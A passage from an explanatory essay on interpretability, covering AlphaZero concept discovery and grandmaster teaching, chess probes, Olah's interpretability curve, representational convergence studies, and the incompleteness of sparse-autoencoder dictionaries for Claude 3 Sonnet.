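Layer 19 is the end of the network's main body, and layer 23 is in the part that proposes moves. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those from the human games, about 5%, even though the ranks of the positions are almost equal. This means something in AlphaZero's games produces activations that the human games do not. Schut and colleagues informally use rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, but the comparison is loose because rank counts every direction equally, however faint. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so the table compares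 how AlphaZero represents two collections of games. A grandmaster may understand ideas that never came up in the human collection.

### How a rejected move reveals a concept

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They had it play 1,308 games against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final version and a slightly weaker, earlier version preferred different moves.

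In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The method assumes that the chosen line is better for some reason, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the activations. For example, the chosen line might give the pieces more freedom to move. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activation at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for the activation at the same step of a rejected line, the method looks for a vector v, a list of weights, that solves

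minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The symbol ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small favours vectors that use only a few of the network's numbers. If the point of the line is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (A vector of zeros would meet these conditions as written, so a working version also has to require some minimum difference.)

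Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Its activations are (5, 2, 3) and then (1, 4, 6) along the chosen line, and (5, 4, 1) and then (3, 2, 2) along the rejected line. Only the third number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so the vector (0, 0, 1) meets the conditions and is a candidate for the reason behind AlphaZero's choice.

The method worked well on concepts that people already know. Schut and colleagues tested it on 14 strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles, and at layer 19 the vectors met the conditions on 92% of the puzzles held back for testing. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when they pushed its activations further along that theme's vector, so the vectors had some influence on its play.

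Finding a vector for an unknown concept proves very little. A vector in layer 19 has 16,384 adjustable numbers, while a single position supplies perhaps a few dozen conditions for it to meet. Some vector will therefore almost always fit, even if AlphaZero chose the move only because its search happened to find a good continuation. Most of the evidence has to come from the two filters that follow.

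### The teachability and novelty filters

Schut and colleagues also require that one player or program be able to teach a concept to another. To test this for each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

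Schut and colleagues trained other students with the same teacher on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to test whether having a stronger teacher was enough to explain the improvement. These students improved much less. In the examples they show, a student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from at least 10,000 steps of ordinary training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts cannot be taught. Many of the discarded vectors may have represented things that even early versions knew, or peculiarities of a single position.

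The novelty filter then asks whether directions from AlphaZero's games describe a vector better than directions from human games do. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the main directions in the activations from human games, and a₁, a₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a vector v is

novelty(v) = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where both sums run over the first k directions. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible reconstruction of v from human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's directions. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if the human error was larger for every k they tried.

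For example, suppose v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and k = 2. If the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the best reconstruction misses the 0.8 component, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it misses the 0.6 component, which leaves 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, so the vector passes, although part of it lies along a human direction that AlphaZero's set lacks. A vector passes the filter if it fits AlphaZero's games even slightly better than human games. AlphaZero's directions may also fit better partly because the candidate vectors come from AlphaZero's games.

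The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether the concepts were useful to people. They recruited four of the world's strongest players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They spent two hours solving the first set of puzzles, one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

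The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the first set twice, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that their reasoning was wrong.

All four improved. These are the counts in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), with percentages worked out from them:

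| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |

The 2023 preprint gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The journal version gives 7 out of 15 but still reports the preprint's gain of 6 points. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 51 afterwards.

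### A concept that one player learned and another that did not transfer

For one concept, a player solved none of the first four puzzles and later solved two of four new ones. In one of the early puzzles, the player moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then brings the bishop back to the square the player chose. The pawn advance slightly weakens Black's king. Several moves later, this allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop (nine points for six by the usual count) and then simply continue developing the other pieces. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

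In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and prepares to advance a pawn in front of its king. Most players would leave the pawn where it is, and the grandmaster called the advance "not natural". In the final stage, the same grandmaster found a move that forces an enemy rook into a passive position before White starts to play on the other side of the board, and another that prevents an important pawn advance while making Black's pieces more active.

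It is hard to say what these puzzles have in common. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, which would fit many good chess moves. Their graph of links between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones connects this concept with gaining space and recapturing material. But the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a few links do little to distinguish this concept from others.

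The concept that did not transfer involves playing for space while accepting a loss of material. In a puzzle from the first stage, White is a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn near White's king but did not notice where AlphaZero would put the queen next. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero keeps pushing the pawn, which weakens Black's position. Since the grandmaster had got the first puzzle right, the difficulty may have been judging how much space matters in a particular position, rather than understanding the idea itself.

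### Whether the grandmasters learned new concepts

The study had no control group, so it is hard to say why the scores rose. The players could have become better at guessing the kind of move AlphaZero plays, or the final puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for more complicated and counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. Their earlier experiment with network students did have a control, in which some networks trained on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have shown how much of the improvement depended on the concepts.

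Kramnik also co-authored the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues, for which he analysed AlphaZero's games, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style well.

The number of puzzles is small. Of the 13 concepts tested, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The journal version gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with these counts the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant at that minimum. A cruder test that uses only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about one time in nine.

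AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect standard for scoring the players' answers. Schut and colleagues did not require it to be clearly better than the alternatives, because they worried this would exclude interesting strategic positions. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forces the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and gains nothing by finishing sooner, whereas human opponents get tired. A player who agrees with AlphaZero more often may therefore have adopted its priorities without understanding chess any better. But the scores may also miss some learning, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another one.

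The teachability filter is a more basic limit. The preprint concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the study examined only concepts that had already passed a test of whether they could be taught, so it could not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Passing the test also did not guarantee that people could learn a concept, because the students in the test were networks with the same design as the teacher. The journal version calls the result a proof of concept, and the abstract on the website of Schut's Oxford research group describes the human study as preliminary.

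Many of the discoveries also look like familiar ideas ranked differently. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. After studying AlphaZero's solution to one puzzle, a grandmaster called it technically strong "but again within [the] human perspective". This supports a weak form of the worry's first premise. The best players in the world missed plans that AlphaZero found, but those plans consisted largely of ideas they already knew.

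Schut and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that any description in words will make a concept resemble older ones, because the words come from older ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. This is reasonable, but it also means that nobody can tell from the descriptions alone whether the concepts are new. Even if they only recombine older ideas, an existing vocabulary might not cover them. A dictionary with latents for space, material and king safety might describe each position correctly and still have no latent for the plan that connects the positions, much as latents for invoices and transfers would not capture money moving in a circle.

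### Asking a language model for the label

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without a description, but a latent in an interpretability vocabulary needs a label. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested how well eight language models can explain why a chess engine prefers one move to another.

Each model saw four positions that can arise after the engine's move and four that can arise after a weaker one. It had to propose properties, written as short computer programs, that hold only in the first group. Press and Golubev then tested the properties on 24 new positions. Some of these came after the engine's move and a later mistake that gave the advantage away, so they looked much like the good positions. The score was the lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds of position.

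Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. For one move, it proposed that White's queen stands on one particular square and Black's on another. This was true of the examples but had nothing to do with why the move was good. An explainer model can produce a wrong label this way because the label fits every example it has seen.

The models did better when they first built a list of properties that positions can have. Each model proposed properties one at a time and kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. It then explained individual moves with properties from its list, and Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in about 60% of their choices, a margin that could be due to chance. Most of the lists contained the same textbook properties, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. The method can show that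 a property helps distinguish good positions from bad ones, but not that the engine uses it.

### When a probe stops finding human concepts

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report what looks like more direct evidence of unfamiliar concepts. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight securely placed deep in enemy territory. In the early layers, the probes recognised these concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

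They also created 240 test positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. The best type of probe, trained on ordinary chess, lost 4 to 11 percentage points on these positions. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the model also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so it may recognise less in those positions.

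The fall in accuracy in the deeper layers also has more ordinary explanations. The model reads the position as text, followed by a move, and two of the three types of probe look only at the activation for the move. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board or the other, which the move itself often reveals. A probe could do well in an early layer by recognising a pawn move on the right-hand side. Later layers may replace that information with an assessment of how good the move is, and accuracy would then fall even if no new concept had appeared.

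The third type of probe reads the activations for the whole text, so it could find a concept that has moved elsewhere. Its accuracy was lower throughout and also tended to fall with depth. But this probe is a very simple network that combines the 79 tokens in the same way for each of the 1,024 numbers in an activation, so it would miss a concept that the model stores in a more complicated form.

McGrath and colleagues faced the same question when some of their concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggest that the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or may have encoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. A probe cannot distinguish either case from one in which an unfamiliar concept has replaced the original.

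When McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's evaluation were furthest off, they found 12 in which the prediction was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, usually halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such moments because its search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for what comes next. The disagreement came from a familiar idea, which Stockfish handles in its search and AlphaZero in its network, not from an unknown concept.

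Stronger play can also rely on deeper layers for concepts that humans already know. Maia-3 is a small chess transformer that imitates human players at a strength the user sets. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of its 128 attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) in turn and measured how much the model's score for a given move changed. As the setting rose from beginner to expert, the computation behind a knight fork of the king and queen, a tactic every club player knows, moved deeper by an average of 0.88 layers out of eight. However, Maia-3 learned from human games, so its deeper layers were less likely than AlphaZero's to develop unfamiliar concepts.

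Another approach examines which moves each layer favours instead of what the layer encodes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies it to Leela, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and measures how those moves would change king safety, material and other quantities. A concept can then show up through its effect on play even if no probe can detect it. But the quantities come from Stockfish 8, so none of them would directly measure a concept that its programmers never thought of.

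## Do stronger models' concepts move towards human ones or away from them?

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, so it is a poor guide to models that learn from human writing and photographs. Chris Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, suggested that as such models improve, their concepts become more human-like until the models reach roughly human ability, then increasingly unfamiliar. Others expect capable models to converge on the same concepts because they all learn about the same world. If people also use those concepts, the first premise of the worry is mostly false.

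### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger (2019), writing as evhub in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published Olah's idea as a graph of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand. For example, a linear regression that predicts house prices has one coefficient for floor area and another for distance from the station. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. A small image classifier might recognise dogs by a mixture of fur texture, grass and ear-like edges. A larger classifier has room for a proper concept of a dog, so interpretability rises again. It falls around human-level performance, as the concepts become "still crisp but now quite alien".

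The evidence for the rise came from image classifiers. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. In a comment on a later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he described a longer series: a model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, large convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah called these observations unsystematic. He had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a "vague intuition" that might be wrong. None of these models was far beyond human ability, so the series provides no evidence for the final fall, the part that matters for the worry.

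When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, the go program that preceded AlphaZero, would be on the graph, Olah said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward slope to begin with concepts that are very useful but increasingly hard to learn. The grandmasters' partial success with AlphaZero's plans fits this description. Hubinger suspected that the fall reflects the limits of unaided humans, in which case people with strong AI assistance might avoid it.

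Neel Nanda objected that language models don't follow the curve. One-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might belong with the simple models on the left, and that the large models of the time might still be in the dip. That is possible, but it makes the curve hard to test, because almost any result would fit somewhere on it.

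Olah also listed other possible causes of the pattern. Small models may memorise peculiarities of their training data or pack more features into superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision. He suspected a mixture, with superposition as the main cause in language models. If superposition is the cause, a better dictionary could make a model more interpretable without changing its concepts.

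Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, pointed out that a familiar concept can still be hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot recover most human concepts from the brain's wiring. A fall in interpretability could therefore mean that a model's concepts have become stranger, or only that the available tools work less well on it.

### Asking people what a feature means

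*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units in nine vision models. For each of 80 units per model, participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Participants did no better on larger models or on models trained on more data, and the newest models appeared less interpretable than older ones.

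Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32. Apparently they could rule out the wrong answer because it resembled the images that hardly activated the unit. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

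Colin and colleagues then ran a different test on six models, using latents from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on images labeled by people. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data and serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. Participants studied nine images that activated a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one experiment, they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to be active. In the other, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 participants.

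| Model | Finding the place (chance = 50) | Similarity of different people's descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to a human observer. This would be the falling part of Olah's curve, but their results also suggest a more ordinary explanation. The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a latent's activity was within an image, which correlated at 0.91 with the score for locating that activity. A latent for overcast light would be active across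 the whole picture, so people would find it hard to locate even though the concept is familiar. ViT-B also had an advantage because it learned from human categories and the experimenters selected latents that mattered for sorting images into such categories.

The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely unrelated. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations for image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into objects) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and those on a third benchmark were close to zero. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate decline in interpretability as models improve.

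People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its latents least accurately and agreed least about what they meant. A person who mislabels a latent may therefore not suspect the mistake, which supports the third premise of the worry.

### Why models might converge

The main argument for the opposite prediction is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it will burst a balloon needs only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. Almost all the other details average out before they affect anything at a distance. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that many different kinds of learning system will find roughly the same summaries, and that human concepts are largely these summaries. A "tree"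 would then be a natural unit for anyone who has to predict a forest with limited computing power, though a system that could simulate every particle would not need concepts such as "tree" or "temperature".

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's version, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough about either will represent the world that produced both.

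Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. The more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to find the best of these. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

For one type of training, they also give a mathematical argument. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. Under certain conditions, the dot product of its activations for two things a and b ends up equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

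PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose beaches appear in 10% of scenes, boats in 10%, and both together in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1%. The pair is five times as common as that, so its PMI is log 5. A network trained on photographs and one trained on captions should learn the same PMI if each photograph corresponds to exactly one caption and nothing is lost in either. Real data do not meet this condition, because captions leave out most of what is in a picture and, as Huh and colleagues note, it is unclear how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

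### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by which inputs each represents as similar, because individual activation values mean different things in different networks. They give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they find the k nearest other pairs in each model and count how many are on both lists. The alignment score is that count divided by k, averaged over all pairs.

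Here is a small example with four scenes and k = 1:

| Scene | Nearest picture (vision model) | Nearest caption (language model) | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Desert | Harbour | 0 |
| Desert | Beach | Beach | 1 |
| Harbour | Beach | Beach | 1 |
| Ski slope | Desert | Beach | 0 |

The vision model puts the beach next to the desert because both are sandy, while the language model puts it next to the harbour because captions for both mention the sea. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. Random choices would score about 0.33, since each scene has three possible neighbours.

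Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. However, the best-matched pair scored only 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

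### How much of the convergence holds up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures give higher scores when activations contain more numbers, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

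To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and compute the score again, many times over. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A score of 0.30 with τ = 0.25, for example, shrinks to about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry. The correlation between one such measure and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

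Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then challenged the evidence from shared neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. If a million more pictures were added to the example above, the models might make different but sensible choices. The vision model may match the beach with another one photographed from the same angle, while the language model may choose a caption that names the same bay.

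Koepke and colleagues increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the score, which is the share of neighbours the two have in common, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger number of candidates does not by itself explain the fall. With a million candidates, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model noticeably better than weaker ones did.

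Agreement held at a coarser level. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same however many items they added. Gröger's result also measures this coarser agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%. Both kinds of model place a beach near other coastal scenes, but they arrange those scenes differently. More detailed captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words.

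Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend had not continued in newer language models on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Recent models scored higher on these tests but didn't match the vision model any better. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

Their results count less against convergence among language models, which matters more for these vocabularies. The similarities between detailed captions within a category were almost the same in six language models from different families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the captions described pictures of ordinary things, where there is least reason to expect new concepts. Language models also learn from much of the same text. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that this makes the similarity weaker evidence, since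 the models may only be getting better at capturing quirks of the same data.

According to the article, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, considers common features more informative than differences because science looks for universals. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks the differences reveal more. Researchers need to study the differences to find out what a vocabulary leaves out.

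### Convergence on something other than human concepts

Even complete agreement among models would not show that they agree with people. Physicists share the concepts of quantum mechanics, but those concepts are very different from the ones people without physics training use. Strong models could likewise agree on concepts that no human has. This is more likely if the argument that few representations work for many tasks is right and human concepts are not among the best ones.

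Where models do resemble people, the cause may be that they learn from human text and from pictures that people chose to take. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect less convergence among systems built for one special purpose, such as predicting protein structures. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging, but points out that in Huh's mathematical argument they converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the process that generates the data. A model that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that measure things people cannot perceive, would learn different statistics.

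The scores also don't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a model has an internal state that occurs when it sees a dog or a fox at dusk. The state might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and always be right. Even if a second model has a state that occurs on exactly the same occasions, that perfect match doesn't show which description is correct. A labeller who sees only the clearest examples will write "dog" in either case.

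Direct comparisons with people provide better evidence. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text place colours at distances similar to those people perceive. The original researchers reported a closer resemblance in larger models. Colin and colleagues compared their six vision models with human judgements of how similar broad categories are, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Models that agreed more with people on this also had more interpretable latents, with correlations of about 0.85. Colours and animals are concepts one would expect stronger models to keep, so these results support convergence where there was least reason to doubt it.

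### How a rare concept can escape the comparison

Two models can have almost the same overall geometry and still differ in a concept that matters. For example, 50 of 100,000 business documents might record money moving in a circle between firms. A stronger model groups those 50 together, while a weaker one scatters them among ordinary invoices. The alignment score is the average share of each document's neighbours that the two models have in common. If the models share no neighbours for the 50 documents and all neighbours for the rest, the score is 0.9995. If the test set contains no such documents, the score is 1. Explained variance can also miss differences in rare concepts.

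Measures of overall geometry can be even less sensitive to rare concepts. In one of Koepke's comparisons, three directions in the activations accounted for 80% of the score on a common measure. A concept that affects only a few documents would barely change that score.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoid some of this averaging by comparing individual neurons. For language models, they ran two independently trained models on the same 10 million tokens or so, and matched a pair of neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. They did this for language models of up to 30 billion parameters and for vision models of up to 5 billion. As models grew, the number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the total:

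shared neurons = c × (all neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

where c is a constant that depends on the models compared. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%.

In vision models, Dravid and colleagues had a language model judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed one coherent thing. As the models grew, coherent sets became more common among shared neurons and less common among the rest. Olah's and Nanda's impressions could therefore both be accurate, since a larger model can have more neurons with a clear meaning and also a larger proportion without one.

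In language models, the shared neurons also became more specialised, responding more often to code and mathematics. One distinguished JavaScript functions almost perfectly from functions in other programming languages. This is some evidence that models converge on concepts human specialists already have as they grow, though these models were all far weaker than the best models of 2026.

Dravid and colleagues explain the growing group of unshared neurons without assuming that unfamiliar concepts accumulate there. In their mathematical model, only the most useful features get their own neurons, and the rest are mixed together differently in each network. Two models could therefore share a rare feature without having matching neurons for it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to separate the mixtures first, for example with sparse autoencoders.

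## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: what large feature dictionaries left out

A sparse autoencoder can isolate a feature only if one of its latents learns it. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries with many millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same on GPT-4. These were among the strongest language models of the time. Both dictionaries were far from complete, even for the models they were trained on.

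### Looking for London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were general. For example, one was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

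To test how complete the dictionaries were, the researchers looked for latents that represented specific things Claude 3 Sonnet knows about. For each thing, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any of the five labels referred specifically to that thing. "Mid-20th-century physicists" would not count for Feynman, but "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely would.

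Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 of the 32 were missing.

The test probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. It misses a latent ranked sixth on the list, and if Sonnet labels a latent for Lewisham "places in south London", the test counts Lewisham as missing even though the latent exists and only its label is wrong. The test could also understate the gap. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to concepts in an image model and found that even untrained dictionaries scored higher as they grew, presumably because more latents give more chances of an accidental match.

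A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who knew what to look for could find a missing borough the same way. Combining latents would not help with the accounts in which money moves in a circle, because invoices, transfers and round sums also occur together in honest accounts.

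### How common a concept has to be

The missing concepts were mostly rare ones. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in data similar to the dictionaries' training data. Often-mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while obscure ones did not. The count is rough because a search for "lead" also finds the verb.

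In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. (Many latents in large dictionaries are dead, which means they are never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.) This gives approximate thresholds:

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Working latents | Mentions per billion tokens for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
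| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 85 |

If the name of a borough occurs once in 50 million tokens, the largest dictionary will probably have no latent for it. A dictionary would need about 50 million working latents, more than four times as many as the largest one has, for an even chance of having one.

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents, or 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues suggested that the training data would have to grow in proportion if each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its feature. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 85 × 85, or roughly 7,000. The team considered it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders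 of magnitude too small. They also expected finding every feature in every layer to take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

Part of the reason is that rare features have little influence on training. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average training signal for a feature's direction in the dictionary is proportional to the fraction of inputs in which the feature is active. A feature that appears once in a million inputs therefore gets a thousandth of the signal of one that appears once in a thousand. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor, and reports that it learns rare features better. Better methods may therefore lower the threshold, though no method can learn a feature from data that never contains it.

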